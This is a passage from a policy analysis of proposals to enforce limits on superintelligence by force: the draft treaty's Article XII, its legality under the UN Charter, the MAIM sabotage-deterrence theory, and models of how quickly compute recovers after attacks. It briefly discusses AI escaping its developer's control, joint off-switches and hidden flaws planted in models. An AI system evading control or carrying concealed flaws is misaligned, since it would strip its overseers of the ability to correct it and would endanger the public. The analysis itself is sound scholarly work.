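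Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) argues that force used to enforce an agreement should be lawful, by which he means that people can predict and avoid it, as they avoid prison by paying their taxes. He rejects attacks by individuals and says they would also be futile, because other companies would buy the chips and carry on. In his example of lawful force, North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear weapons, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He says other governments should tell it to shut the site down or see it destroyed. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but thinks the possibility should not stop those governments from carrying out the threat.

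Yudkowsky conceded in 2023 that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and that an alliance prepared to strike a non-signatory would be extraordinary. He did not expect governments to adopt his proposal.

### How Article XII would work

Article XII of the draft treaty turns the idea into a procedure. Its two versions have almost the same wording but involve different institutions. The first is in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published in September 2025 on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The website describes the drafters as "not well-versed in international law". The second is in the November 2025 report by Scher and colleagues.

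| | Book website, September 2025 | MIRI report, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency that runs the agreement | International Superintelligence Agency | Coalition Technical Body |
| Executive Council | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first |
| How the Council decides | Mostly by majority | By consensus |
| Who reviews an attack | The Council, which reports to a conference of all members | The Council |

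A member may take a Protective Action if it has credible evidence that a government or private group, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence in breach of its limits, or is about to start. Under the website's definitions, any unauthorised training run above the limits automatically counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. A company that secretly used slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP, less than DeepSeek-V3 needed, could give every member grounds to act. The action must be "necessary and proportionate", which ought to rule out an air strike in such a case, but the member taking the action would be the first to judge whether it met that standard.

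Before using force, members should normally try trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. They may skip these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A breakout would nearly always qualify, since the largest clusters could finish a frontier training run within weeks.

A separate article on disputes would give an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The Executive Council could then order more monitoring, make the government give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend a Protective Action. Scher and colleagues hope this is quick enough that members will wait for a ruling before using force, but Article XII does not require them to wait.

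Protective Actions range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military attack. The attacker may not use them to annex territory or overthrow a government. As soon as security permits, it must publish a statement of the action's purpose, the activities and assets targeted, and the conditions under which it promises to stop, but it does not have to publish its evidence. The action must end when the agreement's authorities certify that the forbidden work has stopped, when the other side verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed. The Council reviews each action and can penalise a member that attacked without good reason.

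Members also agree not to treat a "measured" Protective Action as a provocation. They promise not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions, and accept that it is neither aggression nor a justification for using force in return. These promises would bind even a member whose own cheating prompted the action. They apply only to actions that meet the article's requirements, however, and a government under attack would almost certainly deny that the action met them.

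### Self-defence under the UN Charter

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state. The two main exceptions are self-defence and action that the Security Council authorises. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

Article XII relies on Article 51 and argues that self-defence may require "pre-emptive actions" because superintelligence could arrive so quickly and do so much harm. Lawyers disagree about whether a state must wait until an attack has begun. Many would let it respond to an imminent one, under a standard that comes from the *Caroline* incident. In 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later wrote that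 the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

Most lawyers reject preventive self-defence against dangers that may arise later, and the wording of Article 51 of the UN Charter does not support it. Nobody can reliably test a claim about what a rival will do in several years, so almost any state could use such a claim to justify a war. A distant danger also leaves time for other remedies. In 2002 the United States claimed a broad right to act early, but few governments accepted it. A UN panel replied in 2004 that a state with good evidence should take it to the Security Council, because allowing one state to strike preventively would allow all states to.

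Article XII applies the idea of imminence to the forbidden AI work, but the law of self-defence requires the attack itself to be imminent. Even if a developer later lost control of its model, the resulting harm would be an accident rather than an armed attack. Supporters could reply that the last chance to stop a superintelligence comes before anyone finishes training it. Some governments accept a similar argument about the last opportunity to stop a terrorist attack, but they usually have evidence that a group intends to kill people. To justify attacking a training cluster, they would have to show that an unfinished model would be both superintelligent and uncontrollable, and no test can establish that.

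Under the accepted rules set out by the UN's International Law Commission, a plea of necessity cannot excuse breaches of the most fundamental norms, including the ban on aggression. The plea can excuse a state that breaks other obligations to escape a grave and imminent danger, so it might seem closer to the drafters' reasoning.

A threat of force can be illegal even if no strike follows. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a state may not threaten force that it would be unlawful to use. The warning Yudkowsky would send to North Korea would therefore break the UN Charter unless the strike itself would be legal.

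### Countries that never joined

A treaty cannot impose duties on a country without its consent. If India stayed out of the agreement, the members could give up their own right to object to an attack on India, but not India's right to be free from attack. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's duties under the Charter also override its duties under any other treaty.

In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, a reader said he knew of no treaty that allowed force against a non-signatory that had not attacked a member first. Yudkowsky had cited Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent, but the reader pointed out that the strike was unlawful, and the Security Council unanimously condemned it.

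Scher and colleagues list other cases, including Operation Desert Fox, in which the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors. The two countries said that earlier Security Council resolutions authorised the bombing, but Russia and China disagreed. Such cases show that powerful states sometimes use force to stop weapons programmes, but they do not establish a legal right to do so.

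The legal case for force is stronger against a country that has joined the agreement, because it consented in advance. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Lawyers still dispute whether such consent holds if the government objects when the troops arrive. The African Union's members decide collectively whether to intervene, whereas Article XII lets one member act alone.

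### What the Security Council could authorise

The Security Council could give an agreement much firmer legal support. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can declare a threat to the peace, impose sanctions and authorise force. It does not need to wait for an armed attack; in 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. Its binding decisions apply to every UN member, so it could order countries outside the AI agreement to respect the limits. In 2004 it similarly required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups.

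Authorising force takes nine of the UN Security Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. Each can therefore veto any authorisation of force against itself or its allies. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes under Chapter VII, which covers the use of force.

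If the United States and China led the agreement, they would probably not veto UN Security Council action against a small country that tried to build superintelligence, but Russia might. If Russia itself stayed out and built a large training cluster, the Council could do nothing about it. Scher and colleagues list an appeal to the Council among the steps to try before force, but Article XII does not require members to stop if the appeal fails.

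### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict governs what either side may attack once fighting starts, whether or not the war itself is legal. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, explains how it applies to a data centre with both civilian and military users. The site may be a lawful target if it meets two conditions:

1. Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
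2. Destroying all or part of it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

UNIDIR adds that the second condition does not depend on whether the owner has spare capacity elsewhere. Even when a site meets both conditions, the attacker must take feasible precautions to protect civilians and call off the attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

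This test does not fit the purpose of Article XII very well. A cluster that processes an army's intelligence could be a lawful target in wartime even if it never trained a model. A company training a superintelligence for commercial use might contribute nothing to military action, however dangerous its work. An attacker could argue that the model had a military purpose because an army planned to use it, but would need evidence of the plan. UNIDIR calls the March 2026 drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centres in a military operation. No public information showed whether the sites supported military operations, so outsiders could not tell whether they were lawful targets.

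Civilian harm could extend well beyond the building if hospitals or emergency services relied on its computers, and lawyers disagree about how much of this indirect harm an attacker must count. The website's version of the treaty would reduce the problem slightly by having members keep AI chips apart from other computers. Under Article XII, attackers are to limit civilian harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This standard is looser than the law of armed conflict, which would still bind the attackers.

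Chinese companies rent many of their chips abroad, so an attack on a Chinese training run might hit a data centre in Malaysia. The attack would then be an unlawful use of force against Malaysia, even if its government knew nothing about the run.

### Whether written rules would restrain force

Most arms control agreements do not say that members may attack a violator. Scher and colleagues explain that they made the threat explicit because deterrence is central to their agreement, and because countries will be less likely to test a rule they understand. Making it explicit also let them set limits on attacks. A government frightened enough to attack would probably do so even without a treaty, but Article XII would at least require it to state its aims and face a review.

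Yudkowsky argues that unclear warnings have helped start wars. He cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook polite British diplomacy for weakness, and says that Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake about Kuwait in 1990. The Kuwait case supports him better, because a week before the invasion the American ambassador told Saddam that Washington took no position on his border dispute. Britain had publicly guaranteed Poland's independence five months before Germany invaded, so Hitler's doubts were more about whether Britain would act than about what it had said. Article XII could leave the same doubt, because it allows members to attack but does not oblige any of them to.

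Readers of the essay on the forum LessWrong had the same disagreement in 2023. One argued that treaties with clear boundaries and known penalties make wars less likely. Another called the proposal "absolutely a call for violence", because it would impose the treaty on countries that had never agreed to it. In a 2026 debate, Shapira defended the essay as having the same structure as any proposal for international law. That comparison fits how a treaty might punish its own members, but ordinary treaties give no right to attack countries that haven't joined.

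The reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought such an agreement would be "very incendiary" and would set a bad precedent. He noted that nuclear weapons had spread less than many experts feared, without any treaty that authorised attacks on suspected reactors. A government could also cite Article XII to justify an attack it wanted to make for other reasons, or attack in good faith on bad intelligence. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, based largely on claims about illegal weapons that proved false. Article XII would have forbidden the overthrow of Iraq's government but might have permitted air strikes on suspected sites based on the same claims.

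The drafters could answer part of this objection by requiring inspectors to confirm the evidence before anyone used force. Inspections would take time, and a suspect could delay an attack further by refusing entry. An exception for refusals would prevent that delay, but it would again allow attacks based on weak evidence.

### Whether the clause could apply to the United States or China

On paper, Article XII would apply to both countries. Under the November version, each would stop the Executive Council from recommending force against it or condemning its attacks. Yet neither would need the Council's permission to attack. If China had credible evidence of a secret American training run, the agreement would let it strike a data centre in Texas and would forbid the United States to retaliate. It is hard to imagine the leader of either country keeping a promise not to retaliate. US senators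 might refuse to approve the treaty because of this clause alone.

The September version would let a majority of 15 countries recommend force against a permanent member of the Security Council. Any country that acted on the recommendation would be attacking a nuclear power without the Council's authority.

Military enforcement is therefore plausible mainly against weaker countries, and this would give those countries another reason to resent an agreement led by two superpowers. Scher and colleagues mention some alternatives that might work better between the superpowers but did not include them in the draft. Each government could have a switch that permanently disabled the other's large clusters, or both could keep important clusters in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if either side left the agreement. Neither method requires an attack on a rival's territory. But a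 switch would let a rival cripple a country's AI services at any time, and neither method would affect chips that a cheating government had hidden.

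## Deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

Article XII would allow force as a last resort under a treaty. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs no treaty, because it relies on what each state would do to protect itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that any state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and that governments should try to make this deterrent more stable. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads Meta's AI work.

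### Why a rival would not wait

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that when a rival is close to building superintelligence, a government is in danger whether or not the rival can control it. If the rival keeps control, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to defeat every other state, perhaps including those with nuclear weapons. If it loses control, the system endangers everyone. They therefore expect the government to act before the rival finishes.

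In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja defended the theory in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. China was then only about six months behind the United States. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had talked of doing a decade's research in a year. If American research suddenly ran at that speed, the United States would make five years of ordinary progress in six months while China made half a year's, and the gap would grow from six months to five years.

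Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* gives several reasons why such a gap might never open or might not be decisive. Progress could stay gradual. China could steal the leading model, although it would have fewer chips to run it on. Nuclear states could protect their weapons well enough to retaliate no matter what the leader had built.

Deterrence depends on whether leaders believe in the danger, and they could underestimate or overestimate it. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence. If the Chinese sceptics are wrong, China might notice the threat too late to respond. If American or Chinese leaders overestimate the danger, they might sabotage a project that threatened nobody.

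### The ladder of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe responses:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is doing
2. Covert sabotage of the project
3. Open cyberattacks
4. Military strikes on data centres
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI

A government that starts with the mildest measures gives its rival a chance to back down before each further step. It can also find out whether milder measures are enough.

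According to Hendrycks and colleagues, states are already in this position, whether or not they have announced it. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier training needs enormous sites that are hard to put underground, that most AI companies have poor security, and that the chip supply chain is fragile. Protecting against all these weaknesses would take a developer so much time and money that it would fall behind.

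The AI blogger Zvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, accepts this claim only in the trivial sense that a nuclear war would presumably end everyone's AI projects. He doubts that states have reliable options short of that. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) asks why nobody has yet observed threats or sabotage against AI projects, beyond export controls. Covert sabotage would be hard to observe, but a threat deters only if the other side knows about it. Press accounts of the 2026 talks between Washington and Beijing describe bargaining over chips and warning channels but don't mention threats to data centres.

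MAIM is a recommendation as well as a prediction. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other which AI activities they would not tolerate and how they would respond. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities, so an attack would kill fewer people, and to agree on how to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. Inspections would help governments tell the two apart, and AI systems could do some of the inspecting without revealing a company's secrets. Later, governments could add off-switches under joint control.

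They would also have to leave their own AI projects open to sabotage. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which strictly limited their missile defences so that neither could hope to start a nuclear war and escape retaliation. The treaty lasted 30 years, and each side could check compliance fairly well by satellite because missile defences need large radars and launch sites. Satellite images might also reveal a data centre under construction inside a mountain, but they could not show a company improving its computer security.

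### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can answer a nuclear attack by destroying the attacker's country. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment. MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, which discourages an action by making it likely to fail.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts the response | A nuclear attack | An AI project that a rival considers an imminent threat |
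| When the response comes | After the attack begins | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response does | Destroys the attacker's country | Disables the project |
| What the responder needs | Weapons that survive the first attack | Knowledge of the project and a way to disrupt it |

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work and argue that MAIM lacks most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of these features are irrelevant to MAIM. A saboteur does not need weapons that survive a first attack, because it acts before its rival can use the new AI. The threat can also deter a developer who could never prove which state carried out the sabotage. This answers the objections about retaliation and attribution, but the saboteur must still detect the project, know when to act and succeed.

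### Seeing the project in time

A government can count a rival's chips and data centres much more easily than it can learn what the rival's researchers have discovered. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them. DeepSeek had published a detailed account of R1's base model, V3, a month earlier, so a government can miss the importance of a project even when the developer is fairly open about it.

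A secretive project would be harder to judge. American agencies would have to penetrate Chinese companies with close ties to the state, although many of those companies release their models openly. Chinese agencies would find American companies easier to penetrate because their security is poor, but they would have to watch at least a dozen that develop frontier models. Either government could also spread false information to make its progress look slower. Spies looking for signs of superintelligence could take ideas for their own country's projects, so the target would have trouble telling monitoring from theft.

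A rival may have little time to investigate and respond. AI Frontiers considers a breakthrough that leads to superintelligence within days or even minutes, which would leave none. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have recursive self-improvement taking months or years. Delaney notes that a very slow advance causes a different problem for MAIM, because the follower could keep up and the leader might never gain a decisive advantage. The theory therefore fits best if AI improves fast enough to frighten a rival but slowly enough for the rival to react.

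A government that is unsure how close its rival is has to weigh two possible mistakes. Suppose it would lose *D* points if the rival achieved dominance, and *C* points by attacking because of the danger of war. If it thinks the rival will succeed with probability *p*, and that an attack would certainly stop it, attacking is the better choice when:

*p* > *C*/*D*

If dominance by the rival would be ten times as bad as the consequences of attacking, the government should attack once it thinks the rival has more than a 10% chance of succeeding. If its estimates are accurate, nine out of ten attacks launched at a 10% chance would hit projects that would have failed anyway. AI Frontiers similarly argues that when missing a real threat would mean losing national independence, waiting for better evidence looks reckless.

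Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, and that MAIM would reduce them through communication and inspections. This is a fair reply if frightened governments would sabotage each other anyway, but if governments would otherwise only race, persuading them to treat a rival's AI project as grounds for sabotage would add a new danger.

### Where to draw the line

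A nuclear attack is a single unmistakable event, but a developer can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems to justify a war. Strategists call this salami slicing. Hendrycks proposes drawing a red line at fully automated AI research by a large fleet of AI systems. He thinks this research would take months and that rivals could notice and disrupt it.

MIRI replies that this is about as late as a government could act. A permitted fleet of AI systems writing software would need only a small change to become a forbidden fleet improving AI. AI's share of research also grows gradually, as companies already report. A developer could keep a few people nominally in charge and deny that its research was fully automated.

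A government could instead object to the abilities that make automated research possible, but MIRI sees problems with this approach too. General models improve at many tasks at once, so a better programming model is probably also better at AI research. A foreign intelligence agency would also have to judge abilities that even the developers cannot reliably predict.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have suggested that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney adds that nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever do so.

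These examples support keeping the threatened response somewhat ambiguous. They are less helpful when the event that would trigger it is also ambiguous. Everyone can see a national blackout or an aircraft crossing a border, but observers can learn little from a training run alone about how close a developer is to superintelligence. It is also hard to know whether vague threats protected the power grid or rivals had other reasons to leave it alone.

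Hendrycks and Khoja add that if diplomacy fails, a state can use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. But the rival might mistake covert sabotage for an ordinary software fault and miss the warning. A clear warning would also make it easier to blame the state responsible.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. David Abecassis, who wrote its critique of MAIM, also co-wrote the draft treaty, which sets limits of this kind. Outsiders could see violations sooner and would have more time to respond. But states would have to give up some useful AI as well as the dangerous kind, and they might doubt that a rival would risk war over a data centre that was not yet dangerous.

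### Whether sabotage would work

Deterrence by denial requires sabotage to have a high chance of success. In the war games *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, participants playing the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both sides usually kept making progress, only more slowly. MIRI reports that Abecassis had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes stopped AI development. He calls this a limited sample, and the results also partly reflect the organisers' assumptions about how well sabotage works.

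The value of a delay to the saboteur depends on its length and on what the saboteur does with the time. Zvi is unsure whether an attack could delay a project by months, and doubts that a few months would be worth much. Delaney suggests that China could also weaken the United States without stopping its research. If China planted hidden flaws in American models, or merely claimed to have done so, American commanders might be afraid to rely on those models.

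### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A nuclear power may doubt that a rival would attack its data centres, because an attack could lead to retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney recall that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might fear the risk of nuclear war more than the risk of American dominance. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American officials might think it was bluffing.

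The history of nuclear proliferation is another reason for doubt. Zvi points out that North Korea bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons. Those weapons were a more familiar danger than superintelligence, and North Korea was much weaker than the United States or China.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand what superintelligence could do. They write that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They also think governments would need little persuasion to begin, because intelligence agencies and military hackers already have the job of spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology. They cite American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme as a parallel. But Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, so the case is better evidence about attacks on weaker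 states than about attacks between nuclear powers.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the real coercion and that sabotage would be self-defence. A frightened government might well agree, though international law would give that view little support.

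States already accept some steps on the escalation ladder more readily than others. A reader who commented on Delaney's analysis thought China was about 95% likely to use the milder forms of sabotage and only 20% likely to attempt direct strikes. If those estimates are roughly right, the threats rivals would find most credible are also the least likely to stop a determined project.

### Whether restraint would pay

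A state will hold back from an AI project only if it expects to end up better off than if it tried and failed. Rehman and colleagues argue that MAIM gives states little reason to hold back, because a state that gave up its project would lose about as much as one whose project a rival destroyed.

A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a state gets *H* points for holding back, *W* points for winning the race and *F* points if it tries but its rivals destroy the project. If sabotage works with probability *s*, holding back is the better choice when:

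*s* > (*W* − *H*)/(*W* − *F*)

The table applies this to some illustrative values.

| Situation | *W* | *H* | *F* | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure is no worse than holding back | 10 | 3 | 3 | No chance is high enough |
| Failure also wastes the investment | 10 | 3 | 2 | 88% |
| Rivals add further punishment | 10 | 3 | −4 | 50% |
| Rivals reward restraint | 10 | 6 | 2 | 50% |
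| The state fears losing control of its own AI | 5 | 3 | 2 | 67% |

The objection from Rehman and colleagues corresponds to the top row of the table. Even near-certain sabotage would not deter a state that had nothing to lose by trying. MIRI therefore expects that governments would have to threaten more than the AI project, which would turn MAIM into deterrence by punishment and make a wider war more likely. In the table, a reward can deter a state as effectively as a punishment, without raising the risk of a wider war. MIRI suggests further research on combining threats with promises to share the benefits of AI.

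Fear of losing control of superintelligence also helps deterrence, because it makes winning less attractive and so a smaller chance of sabotage is enough. A government that believed there was a 50% chance that superintelligence would escape its control might need little deterring, while one that was confident in its engineers could see sabotage as the only serious obstacle.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to stop a rival. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If its rivals threatened only the riskiest methods, it might choose safer ones. And if it fortified its projects and refused to talk, other states would have clearer evidence of its intentions. These would be real benefits, but they fall short of the "assured" malfunction in MAIM's name, since the rival could still finish its project later.

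A state also needs some assurance that it will be safe if it holds back. If China sabotaged American projects while speeding up its own, Delaney expects the United States would escalate rather than slow down. He thinks a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for American ones. The United States would find it harder to promise credibly that it would never use superintelligence against China, because nobody could enforce the promise once it had a decisive advantage. American developers could write a rule into their models against helping to overthrow foreign governments, but Delaney doubts that Washington would want this constraint, and China could not reliably confirm that the models would obey it.

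Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States rejects MAIM, commits in advance to massive retaliation, strengthens its data centres and hides how far its research has progressed. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. It would preserve the chance of an American victory, which some officials may value more than a stable balance.

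### One estimate of the odds

Delaney combined his judgments about these questions into a single estimate. He considered three claims, each on the assumption that those before it were true:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down to avoid a world war | 60% |

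Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, but this estimate is sensitive to its inputs. It would be 15% if each probability were ten percentage points lower, and 39% if each were ten points higher. Delaney adds that even if MAIM took hold, one side might later try to build superintelligence in secret.

The reader who separated mild from severe sabotage was more optimistic, and gave about 60% to a version limited to the lower steps of the ladder. He expected it to delay superintelligence by a few years at most. Another reader thought Delaney's 70% was too high, because Chinese technology companies would keep telling the leadership they were close behind. None of these figures comes from data, but they show how much the forecast depends on what a few leaders in Beijing believe.

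### A route to inspections, or a reason to hide

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage could eventually give way to a verified agreement. Governments will not open their data centres to a rival without a strong reason, and the prospect of repeated sabotage might provide one. Each side would gain by proving its project was harmless. The threat would also discourage cheating after they signed, and inspectors' findings would help governments decide when to carry it out.

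MIRI considers this plan circular. A government needs to see a rival's project before it can threaten to sabotage the project for crossing a red line, but it would get that access only after making a successful threat. It could instead threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, but that would be blackmail, and the target would have reason to resist. MIRI adds that governments would need to examine any access they gained this way with the utmost care.

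Even without such threats, alarm about AI has already led the two governments to hold talks. Neither has yet agreed to inspections, so Hendrycks and Khoja could still be right that governments need more pressure before they will accept them.

The threat of sabotage could also lead states to conceal their AI projects, spread them over more sites and punish leaks. AI Frontiers predicts extreme secrecy on both sides, as in the Cold War. Zvi notes that some countries and armed groups have hidden or fortified their military sites, or put them among civilians, which is the opposite of what MAIM recommends.

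Better algorithms would make frontier training easier to hide, whether states are trying to limit it by treaty or by threatening sabotage, so MAIM works best while that training needs giant clusters. Hendrycks and Khoja describe it as a way to manage the next few years until states can build something more stable.

Delaney notes that a government that favoured MAIM might choose not to give its AI companies the strongest protection against hackers, so that rivals could watch them and would be less tempted to use missiles. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, which requires companies to guard their model weights. A company that left a way in for Chinese intelligence could not be sure that nobody else would use it. Inspections could let rivals see what a project was doing without leaving it open to thieves, but governments would have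 to agree to them first.

Some RAND researchers have suggested other ways to reduce the incentive to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the two countries rely on mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, drawing on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. If a country could withstand the shock of a rival reaching AGI first, it would have less reason to attack that rival's data centres. But resilient AI projects would also be harder to sabotage, so this strategy would weaken the threat that MAIM depends on.

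## What attacks on training clusters would achieve

An AI project may be easy to damage but also easy to rebuild. Whether an attack would stop a rival or only slow it down depends on how fast the rival could replace its chips and what it could do with its remaining chips, models and people.

### How fast compute would grow back

Suppose an attack destroys a share *f* of a country's AI compute, and the remainder then grows *g*-fold a year. The country gets back to its old level after:

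recovery time in years = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) ÷ ln(*g*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If *g* is 2.5, the rate at which chip sales have been growing, a country that lost 90% of its compute would need about 2.5 years to recover, and one that lost half would need about nine months.

The formula assumes that a country with a tenth of its chips left would also add new ones at a tenth of the old rate. But new chips come from factories, which an attack on data centres would not damage. If deliveries continued on their old schedule, the recovery time would be ln(1 + *f*) ÷ ln(*g*), which is much shorter than the original formula gives when losses are heavy.

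| Share destroyed | Recovery if growth depends on surviving compute | Recovery if deliveries continue as planned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 months | 5 months |
| 75% | 18 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 2.5 years | 8 months |
| 99% | 5 years | 9 months |

The last column is optimistic for the country under attack, which would need buildings and power for its new chips. A data centre takes about two years to build, so the country could recover within months only if it had other sites that were already nearly finished. Investors might also refuse to fund more data centres, and insurers might refuse to cover them. Even after regaining its old level of compute, the country would be behind its original plans.

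Both calculations count only chips, but better algorithms would help a country regain its AI capabilities sooner. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a country that lost 90% of its chips could train models as capable as its old ones after about 14 months, even on the slower of the two schedules. Developers would also keep their methods, most of their staff, and any models they had copied to other sites. Damage to chip factories would slow recovery by cutting off the supply of replacements.

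*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. A country that lost 90% of its compute might therefore fall behind by roughly one to two years.

### A simulation of the delay

A quantitative model of attacks on American and Chinese AI hardware includes more of these factors. Its target is the amount of compute, adjusted for better algorithms, assumed to be enough for superintelligence. It projects each country's stock of chips and the progress of its algorithms, which depends partly on having compute for experiments. It then calculates how much losing some of that compute would delay the country in reaching the target. In the model, China's share of the world's AI compute falls from about 14% at the start to 9% by the time of the attack.

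Destroying 50% to 90% of a country's existing compute had little effect on when it reached superintelligence, because so many new chips arrived each year. Stopping chip production as well caused longer delays, but this mattered less once the country had installed most of the chips it needed. The delays were longest when the attacker kept destroying new data centres as they opened, which would amount to a continuing war. The overall estimate is a delay of roughly one to five years. When the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, the delay was at most three years in every scenario.

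These figures depend on forecasts that nobody can yet check, especially the assumption that AI systems will speed up AI research. If progress needed much more hardware than expected, an attack would delay it for longer. The model also assumes that the country under attack is determined to keep racing and that its government will pay for new data centres if private investors give up. A government that was frightened or short of money might stop instead. On the other hand, the model assumes that the attacks succeed, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expresses doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's AI programme with either cyberattacks or strikes.

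A delay of a few years would still matter to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to cause a catastrophe, if researchers could use the time to make it safer. But the model's author expects conditions for that work to be poor, because a country that had just been attacked would probably move its research into protected sites under military control, and would care more about winning than about safety. China would also hurt itself by disrupting the supply of American chips, since its own developers use many of them.

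### Pooling the chips that survive

The country under attack could offset much of the loss by taking over the surviving chips and giving them to its leading developer. The simulation assumes that the government hands over 90% of them and that the developer stops serving customers and uses all its compute for research. These steps nearly cancelled the delay from a combined attack on data centres and chip production. After some smaller attacks, the leading developer had more compute for research than if there had been no attack.

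Figures for the end of 2025 support that result. The United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents, assuming it held 72% of the world's stock. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, around half of them (850,000) for research and development. An attack that destroyed 90% of American compute would have left 1.4 million. If OpenAI had then been given 90% of those for research and development, it would have had about 1.3 million, roughly 50% more than before.

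In practice, the surviving chips would be scattered across smaller sites with slow links between them. They would be better suited to running experiments, or large numbers of AI systems doing research, than to one huge training run. The rest of the economy would lose most of its AI services. A government would also need time to requisition chips from dozens of companies, though an attack on the country would give it a strong reason to do so and probably public support.

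A serious difficulty for MAIM is that a foreign attack could persuade Washington to combine American companies' chips in the kind of single national project that the attacker feared most. At present these companies compete for chips and use many of them to serve customers.

### The Iranian strikes on data centres in the Gulf

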